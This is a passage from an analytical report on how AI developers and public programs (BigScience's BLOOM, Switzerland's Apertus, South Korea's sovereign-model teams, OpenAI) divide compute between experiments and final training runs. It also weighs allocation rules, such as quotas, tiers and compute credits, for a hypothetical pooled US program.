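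The group got the second row slightly wrong. It kept GELU because SwiGLU seemed to run more slowly, then found that the slowdown came from a layer size poorly suited to the chips. By then it had settled the design and could only recommend SwiGLU to others. A few more hours of speed tests before that point would have been enough to correct the mistake.

In the third row, BLOOM used an extra layer that had lost the small test because it reduced accuracy. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that they chose it because it helped a great deal in trials of a 104-billion-parameter model, where training repeatedly became unstable and could not recover. But those trials ran on V100s in a 16-bit number format with a narrow range, which probably caused much of the instability. The A100s in the final run supported a format with a wider range, which solved the problem. BLOOM may therefore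 have given up some accuracy for a layer it no longer needed. Finding out would have required another very large trial on the new chips.

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues also mention later research that found models behave differently above about 6.7 billion parameters. They acknowledge that this casts doubt on whether results at 1.3 billion apply to BLOOM at all. BigScience did use 6.7-billion-parameter models to compare training objectives, but it tested the components in the table at 1.3 billion.

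### How BigScience chose 176 billion parameters

The group estimated that its budget would provide about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming that each chip would do 100 trillion useful FLOP per second and allowing a margin for downtime. Its own scaling curve for English text predicted that the best use of this compute would be a model with 392 billion parameters, trained on 165 billion tokens.

The group treated that as an upper limit on size. With so little text, the model would get hardly any training in the rarer languages, so the group decided on 300 to 400 billion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, this left enough compute for 160 to 200 billion parameters. The group then timed 20 model shapes on the machine and chose one with 176 billion parameters and 70 layers, which ran 3% faster than the closest alternative.

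With hindsight, the model was still far too large. Under the Chinchilla rule, which appeared at about the same time, it would have had 50 billion parameters and been trained on a trillion tokens. BigScience had run its own scaling experiments but repeated the mistake of Kaplan and colleagues by not adjusting the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Le Scao and colleagues add that the group could hardly have followed the Chinchilla rule anyway, since it didn't have a trillion tokens of good multilingual text.

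The group worked sensibly, kept open notes and involved many experts, but its series of small runs of increasing size still led it in the wrong direction. This counts against the view that such a series makes a giant run safe. The group's concern for rare languages brought it closer to the right answer than its forecast did.

### What share went to the final run

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) adds up the electricity used by every BigScience job on Jean Zay. For the final run, it multiplies GPU-hours by the chips' rated power.

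| Use | Electricity (MWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, 176 billion parameters | 433 | 37% |
| Trials with 104 billion parameters | 267 | 23% |
| Models with about 1 billion parameters | 159 | 14% |
| Models with 13 billion parameters | 87 | 7% |
| Models with 6 billion parameters | 52 | 4% |
| Other models | 64 | 6% |
| Evaluation, data processing and benchmarks | 101 | 9% |

The final run lasted 118 days and took 1.08 million of the project's 3.46 million GPU-hours, or 31%. Its share of the electricity was higher, at 37%, because it ran on A100s, which draw more power than the V100s used for some of the other work. An A100 is also about two and a half times as fast at its peak, so if utilisation was similar on both, the final run did about half of all the computing.

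Whichever unit one uses, BigScience put a much larger share into its final run than OpenAI's estimated 10% of R&D compute in 2024. But that share wasn't unusual for its time. Luccioni and colleagues cite a statement by the team behind OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size, that experiments and trial runs roughly doubled the model's carbon footprint.

As in Moshi's logs, a few large runs used much of the experiment compute. The 104-billion-parameter trials alone took more than a third of the electricity that didn't go to the final run. BigScience released no model of that size, so all of their compute counts as experiment compute by the definitions used for OpenAI. The trials led to a fix for an instability that had never appeared in the small models, and gave BigScience a reason to train in a different number format.

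BigScience resembled a consolidated program in that a single group designed one flagship run with a fixed public budget. The allocation also had fixed dates, so the group could decide how large a model to fit into its 18 weeks but couldn't easily use some of those weeks for another round of tests. A state program that reserves its chips a year in advance for a run would face the same constraint.

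### Apertus on Alps

Switzerland's Apertus is a more recent example. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the first version in September 2025 as two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, training the larger model took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 16 times as much as BLOOM.

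Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the 70-billion-parameter run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing a GPU similar to the H100, and the run used up to 4,096 of them (38%) at once. It used about a quarter of the chips' total time over the three months, or about 6% over a full year. The rest went to climate models, weather forecasts and other AI projects.

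The centre can move nodes between groups of users by changing software settings, and it lent Apertus extra nodes to meet release deadlines. It also had a separate set of older A100 chips, which the team used to prepare data and to test and run models. Much of the supporting work therefore didn't need the chips that the final run was using.

But the team still overloaded the shared storage when it converted its text into tokens, temporarily reducing access for other users. Unrelated jobs also slowed the early training runs by using the same storage, until the centre moved the training data to faster disks. An allocation authority that counts only GPU-hours would miss this kind of conflict.

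Several faults appeared only in large jobs. A bug in an Nvidia software library occasionally crashed jobs at startup, and the chance of a crash rose with the number of chips until a large job was almost certain to fail. Ablations on a few nodes would not have revealed this, so the team needed trials on thousands of chips before it could rely on the machine.

### What the Swiss team could not test

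*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version, describes ablations on models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The team then combined the successful changes in a model with 3 billion parameters, which needed 30 to 40% fewer tokens to match the loss of a well-tuned standard model. The 70-billion-parameter run used about 3,500 times as much compute as this test.

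The team also compared its recipe with that of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, on the same text. The Apertus recipe needed 46% fewer tokens to match a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model but only 30% fewer to match a 7-billion-parameter one. The gain may shrink as models get larger, in which case the full run would benefit less. However, the larger Apertus model in this test also had early spikes in loss because its learning rate was too high, so its comparison was less fair to the recipe.

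The learning rate caused more trouble later. Teams normally lower it in the final phase of training, which makes the loss fall faster. The loss did fall faster for the 8-billion-parameter model, but hardly at all for the 70-billion-parameter one. The team's main explanation is that the larger model's learning rate had been too low throughout. The team had no time to work out how the best rate changes with model size or to try more values at scale. The schedule also ruled out a mixture of experts, because nobody had tested one thoroughly enough in time.

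The team ran one experiment inside the final run, switching to 8-bit arithmetic late in training. This raised speed by about 26%, but the loss jumped after some 300 billion tokens, about 2% of the planned total, so the team went back to a saved copy and continued in 16-bit. On a giant run that occupied every chip in a program, a failed attempt covering the same 2% would use far more compute than testing the change beforehand in a smaller model, provided that the smaller model showed the problem.

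Apertus's division of compute is harder to determine. Swisscom (2025), a Swiss telecoms company, reported that the supercomputing centre had devoted over 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and research on other specialised models. If the total was close to 10 million, the 70-billion-parameter run took about 60% of it, and a larger share of the hours used for Apertus alone. This would be the highest final-run share of any case here except Ai2's earlier models, and it fits the team's account of a tight schedule.

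The second version needed about a seventh of the original training compute. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team continued from the first version's weights instead of starting again, training the small model on another 4 trillion tokens and the large one on another 2 trillion.

The team was also adding images and sound, so it had more to learn, which would tend to raise the share of compute used for experiments. Some of its ablations ran on 256 nodes (1,024 chips), more than BLOOM's final run used.

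### Reserving time for other projects

Apertus is one part of the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research program led by ETH Zurich and EPFL. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the program planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU-hours through open calls in 2025, in addition to its core research. Even the lower figure is more than the largest Apertus training run used.

For 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative offered the same amount and separated applications by size. Applicants seeking more than 500,000 GPU-hours can apply twice a year, and each month reviewers consider requests for up to 32,000 GPU-hours. EPFL's *4th Call for Large Projects* reports that the third large call alone allocated 8.5 million GPU-hours.

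A small grant would be enough for more than 200 of the introduction's ablations, and a grant of 500,000 hours would be enough for a training run slightly larger than BLOOM's. With separate calls, someone with a small idea doesn't have to compete directly with a flagship or wait half a year for an answer. But they don't guarantee that the best ideas move on to larger tests, and the grants go to independent researchers who may have no interest in improving Apertus.

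### South Korea's competing teams

South Korea divides its compute among rival teams instead of reserving it for one flagship model. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build "sovereign" foundation models, which are developed at home with little dependence on foreign ones. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the teams. The ministry planned to start with about 500 Nvidia B200 chips for each team that needed them, increase this to 1,000 or more, and eliminate teams roughly every six months until two remained.

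In January 2026 LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage passed the first evaluation, while Naver Cloud and NC AI dropped out. The ministry then held another selection and added Motif Technologies in February, bringing the number of teams back to four. Further evaluations were due later in 2026.

The ministry dropped Naver Cloud because it judged that the company's model relied too much on a component from a Chinese developer, not because the model performed badly. That was reasonable for a program aimed at independence, but it shows that a staged competition rewards whatever its judges measure. Teams that expect an evaluation every six months also have to finish a presentable model each time, which could lead them to favour final runs over experiments with later benefits.

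This arrangement, the opposite of a giant run, repeats derisking and basic ablations in every team, but it gives the government several independent results before it commits most of its chips. It doesn't settle how much compute each team should use for experiments, because each team decides that itself. The amounts are also modest. Five hundred B200s have the capacity of about 1,100 H100s, and OpenAI had about 1,500 times that capacity at the end of 2025.

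### Small budgets and borrowed methods

The pooled 100-day run in the previous section would use about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest Apertus run and more than 30,000 times as much as BLOOM. No public program has had to choose between experiments and a final run at close to that size.

Public teams could also borrow much of what they needed. Le Scao and colleagues describe themselves as practitioners trying "off-the-shelf" solutions, and BLOOM started from the published designs of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Apertus was less conventional, using an activation function that came from research by one of the project's leaders. But the final run's share of compute leaves out the earlier research behind its methods, whether by outsiders or team members. A consolidated program at the frontier would have fewer published methods to rely on, so the public programs' final-run shares are probably too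 high to be a good guide for it.

The mistakes these programs made may apply to a consolidated program better than the percentages by which they divided compute. BLOOM was too large for its compute budget and may have had a layer it didn't need, and the largest Apertus model probably had the wrong learning rate. In each case the team ran its small experiments competently but had no large enough test under the right conditions, or no time to run one. A program with far more chips could run such tests, unless it enlarged its final run so much that it again lacked the compute for them.

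The public cases can't show what happens when a final run stops all other research. BigScience also had V100s on the same supercomputer, and most of Alps was free for other work while Apertus trained. A program that put all its chips into one run would have no other machines for research.

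## Who would decide, and which allocation rules could protect experiments

If the US government pooled the five developers' chips, one official or committee would decide how to split them between experiments and the largest training run, a decision that five sets of executives now make separately. No government has set up such an authority, so the argument that it would favour a giant run rests mostly on incentives, many of which also exist at companies.

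### Why a state project might concentrate too much

Officials who have to defend a budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars have a reason to prefer one visible milestone, such as training the largest model in the world, because it is much easier to publicize than a training recipe that needs a third less compute. But a state can also plan over several generations of models, and it could choose a research milestone that outsiders can check, such as reaching last year's test scores with half the training compute.

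A political deadline adds to the pressure, because experiments that finish after an election or a budget vote come too late to help the people who funded them. Companies often have shorter deadlines. When OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5, its rivals were releasing models every few months. A program with no domestic rivals and several years of guaranteed funding could wait longer for results than any of its members can now.

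Few officials could tell whether a particular ablation was worth its 135 GPU-hours, whereas anyone can understand a record-breaking training run. But officials wouldn't have to judge the ablation themselves. Governments fund plenty of research that leads to no product, and they usually let other scientists choose the projects.

Secrecy could also narrow the range of experiments. If only people with security clearances may use the chips, many foreign researchers and university groups will be excluded, and some ideas that nobody inside the program believes in will go untested. The program could let outsiders run small experiments, which need few chips, on separate machines. This would only partly help, because the outsiders wouldn't learn which of their ideas failed in large models, or why.

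The historical evidence is thin and mixed. BLOOM and Apertus support the worry about deadlines, since both teams ran short of time for tests that might have changed their models. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, because it pursued several ways of making bomb material at once despite having a single goal, wartime urgency and extreme secrecy. When its gun-type design for plutonium failed in 1944, the project could switch to implosion because a smaller group had already been working on it.

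A state also doesn't have to serve customers, and there is better evidence that doing so constrains companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, complained in a video that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Epoch AI estimates that inference cost OpenAI nearly four times as much as its final training runs in 2024. Without customers, OpenAI could have spent that money on the final runs, making them almost five times as large without cutting experiments.

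But a state could put all the freed chips into the final run, as in the pooled example, and researchers would gain nothing.

### How developers decide now

Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until this year, told Hannah Fry in an interview that "50% of our effort is on scaling, 50% of it is on innovation". The quote is from an undated, unofficial transcript on Versolexis. Axios reported his departure from the post in August in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

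Hassabis's even split refers to effort, which could mean people as much as chips. Scaling is also broader than final training runs, since it includes scaling ladders, in which every run is an experiment. We can therefore infer little from his remark about how Google divides its compute, and it is compatible with a final-run share as low as OpenAI's.

Google is also the closest company example of pooling. In April 2026 Hassabis said that merging Google Brain's compute with DeepMind's research culture had helped the combined laboratory speed up over the previous two to three years, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). He was describing his own merger and also credited a more entrepreneurial way of working, so it is hard to tell how much the pooling contributed. The combined laboratory still had to use compute to serve customers.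 In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said that "you've also got to balance serving with training".

Greg Brockman said in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on their compute, and that "the most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has to rank about 300 projects in a laboratory of 500 people, according to the description of the December 2025 podcast *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. He can hardly know most of them in detail, so he probably relies on other people's judgement of small experiments, as officials running a consolidated program would.

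OpenAI also seems to reserve compute in advance. Chiang, in notes on an interview with chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company earmarks a very large part of its compute for the most scalable approaches to general intelligence, even when another use would be more efficient at the time. The notes paraphrase Pachocki and give no percentage. Such a reserve keeps product teams from taking compute from long-term research, but it could also favour large runs over small experiments because it is meant for methods that do best at scale.

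Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks research needs less compute than the leaders use. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is "far from obvious that you need the absolutely largest amount of compute ever" for research. His examples included AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build, which used two chips. He granted that much more compute helps in building the best possible system.

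Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel also cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies spread their compute over many kinds of product and model. He has a commercial interest in this view, but fragmentation matters for a merged program because it would inherit the projects of all five developers. Someone would have to close many of them, as OpenAI did with video generation. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman to explain that decision.

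### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI has tried to reserve compute for research that does not pay off quickly. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got its chips through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned this team down. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

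One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table shows how much the method of calculation matters. It assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled its compute every year after that.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
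| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The percentages are shares of the company's total compute in that year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule.

Five US senators asked in a 2024 letter whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. The company answered on 31 July that it would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), and said the promise had always covered safety work across the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in a post carried by NDTV that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

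The original announcement gives this reading some support, because OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for controlling superintelligent systems, and it described its work on the safety of current models as separate. A broader definition makes the promise easier to keep. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This monitoring is part of operations rather than research, but "safety efforts" could include it.

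The team very likely didn't get the compute it had been led to expect. Kahn's six sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint matches their accounts. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the literal promise, since the four years end in July 2027 and the company has not published the figures needed to check.

The team also depended on Sutskever's influence to get chips. He voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Most of the sources said the shortage then got worse because no one else on the team had enough influence, though one said it had been bad from the start. Either way, the team had to keep arguing for compute that OpenAI had already promised in public.

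### A reserved share for experiments

The simplest rule for a consolidated program is a quota. The authority sets aside a minimum amount of chip time for experiments, and the people in charge of the final run can't use it.

Suppose a rule reserves at least 500,000 H100-years each quarter for experiments, from a pool of 6.13 million H100-equivalents. The director wants to start the giant run early, so he calls its first month a derisking run, which counts as an experiment. A month on the whole pool uses about 511,000 H100-years, so he meets the quota without anyone testing a new idea.

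The program could prevent this by counting any run whose weights end up in the released model as part of the final run. It would also need separate quotas for small and large experiments, and should reserve time on named, well-connected clusters for the large ones. OpenAI's pledge had no such definitions. Public quarterly reports would make evasion harder, as would putting an official who isn't responsible for the launch in charge of the experiment budget.

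### Tiers with promotion

Under this rule, each size of experiment has its own budget, and ideas that do well move to a larger size. The Swiss program already separates applications by size. South Korea eliminates whole teams in stages, whereas under this rule ideas compete with each other.

After the 100-day run in the pooled example, researchers have 2.22 million H100-years left for the year. Split equally among three tiers, at 25% utilisation, that is enough for about 58,000 runs of 10²³ FLOP, 580 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and six runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Only about one run in a hundred can lead to a run in the next tier, so the choice of which ideas to promote matters a great deal.

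Reviewers should look at whether an idea is closing the gap with the current recipe as the runs grow. If they required the idea to beat that recipe in small runs, they would reject recipe B from the earlier example, which pulled ahead only in large runs. They should also keep a few places in the upper tiers for ideas that can't be tested fairly on small models, such as reasoning at length.

### A final run that waits for its forecasts

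The team writes down the loss it expects from the next run in its scaling ladder and how far the result may differ from that prediction. The final run can start only if the result falls within that range.

The forecast for recipe B at 10²³ FLOP was a loss of 2.394. If the trial gives 2.410, recipe B has lost its whole advantage over the old recipe, whose forecast at that size was 2.408. An official organising the launch might still approve it, because the miss is less than 1%. A limit of 0.01 on the difference in loss, agreed in advance, would stop the launch until someone had found the cause.

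The team can defeat this rule by making vague forecasts, so people outside the team should set the limits. A successful forecast also doesn't prove that the recipe is good. BigScience could have passed this test with BLOOM and still trained a model that was far too large, because its mistake affected the whole ladder.

### Interruptible experiments on idle chips

Large runs leave some chips idle, as spares or while engineers look for faults. A scheduler can run small experiments on these chips that save their progress and stop as soon as the main run needs the chips.

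If 2% of the pool stood idle during a 100-day run, experiments would gain about 34,000 H100-years. That is enough for 2.2 million ablations like those in the introduction, far more than the researchers could think of uses for. But one trial at a tenth of the giant run's size needs 168,000 H100-years of uninterrupted time on well-connected chips. Letting experiments use idle chips would therefore keep small ones running during a giant run, but it wouldn't help with large trials, which are the hardest to replace. Small jobs can also slow the main run if they share its storage, as other users' jobs did on Alps.

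### Alternating periods

The program could run experiments on its machines for about nine months of each year and use the other three for the final run. Everyone would know when results are due, and engineers could reorganise the clusters once a year instead of constantly.

However, the boundary between the periods is hard to enforce. If the run crashes in its last week and needs ten more days on every chip, nobody will want to abandon it. Those ten days would take about 84,000 H100-years from experiments, nearly as much compute as OpenAI's usual flagship run uses. The calendar should therefore fix the day researchers get their chips back as firmly as the day training starts. Even with both dates fixed, engineers would need some chips for debugging during the run.

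### Bidding with compute credits

Each team receives credits and uses them to bid for time on particular clusters. The authority doesn't have to judge every experiment, and it can learn from the prices which kinds of clusters are scarce. If teams bid ten times as much for a well-connected campus as for scattered servers, the program is short of large connected sites, which a count of its chips would not show.

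Suppose 100 research teams share credits for the 2.22 million H100-years, or about 22,000 each. A trial at a tenth of the giant run's size would use all the credits eight teams receive in a year. All 100 would benefit from the result, so each has a reason to wait for others to run it. A market in credits would probably produce too few near-frontier experiments unless the program set aside compute for some of them centrally. The final-run team could also outbid everyone if it received enough credits, so whoever hands out the credits still makes the most important decision.

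### What a fixed deadline does to the rules

Now suppose that the government has promised to unveil the model on 31 December.

| Rule | What the allocator has to know | Effect of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved share | Roughly how much research is worth compared with a larger run | Holds if the quota is quarterly, but fails if the program can promise to make up the time later |
| Tiers with promotion | How well results at one size carry over to the next | The lower tiers survive, but the largest experiments go first because they take longest |
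| Forecasts before the final run | How much results normally vary between runs | Fails unless the program has another run ready |
| Interruptible experiments | How quickly each job can stop and restart | Holds, because the experiments don't delay the final run |
| Alternating periods | When the research will be ready and how long the run will take | Fails, because a cautious director starts the run early |
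| Compute credits | How to divide credits among teams | Fails if officials can issue more credits to the final-run team |

The forecasting rule would face the most direct pressure, because it can stop a launch that officials have already announced. A 100-day run must start by 22 September. If a trial misses its forecast on 15 September, the director has a week to find the fault, waive the rule or tell the government there will be no model.

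A fallback approved in advance would give the director another option, such as the 36-day run from the pooled example, which takes no compute from experiments. It could start as late as 25 November and use the older recipe if the fault remained. The researchers would have nine more weeks to find the problem, and the government would still have a model to unveil.
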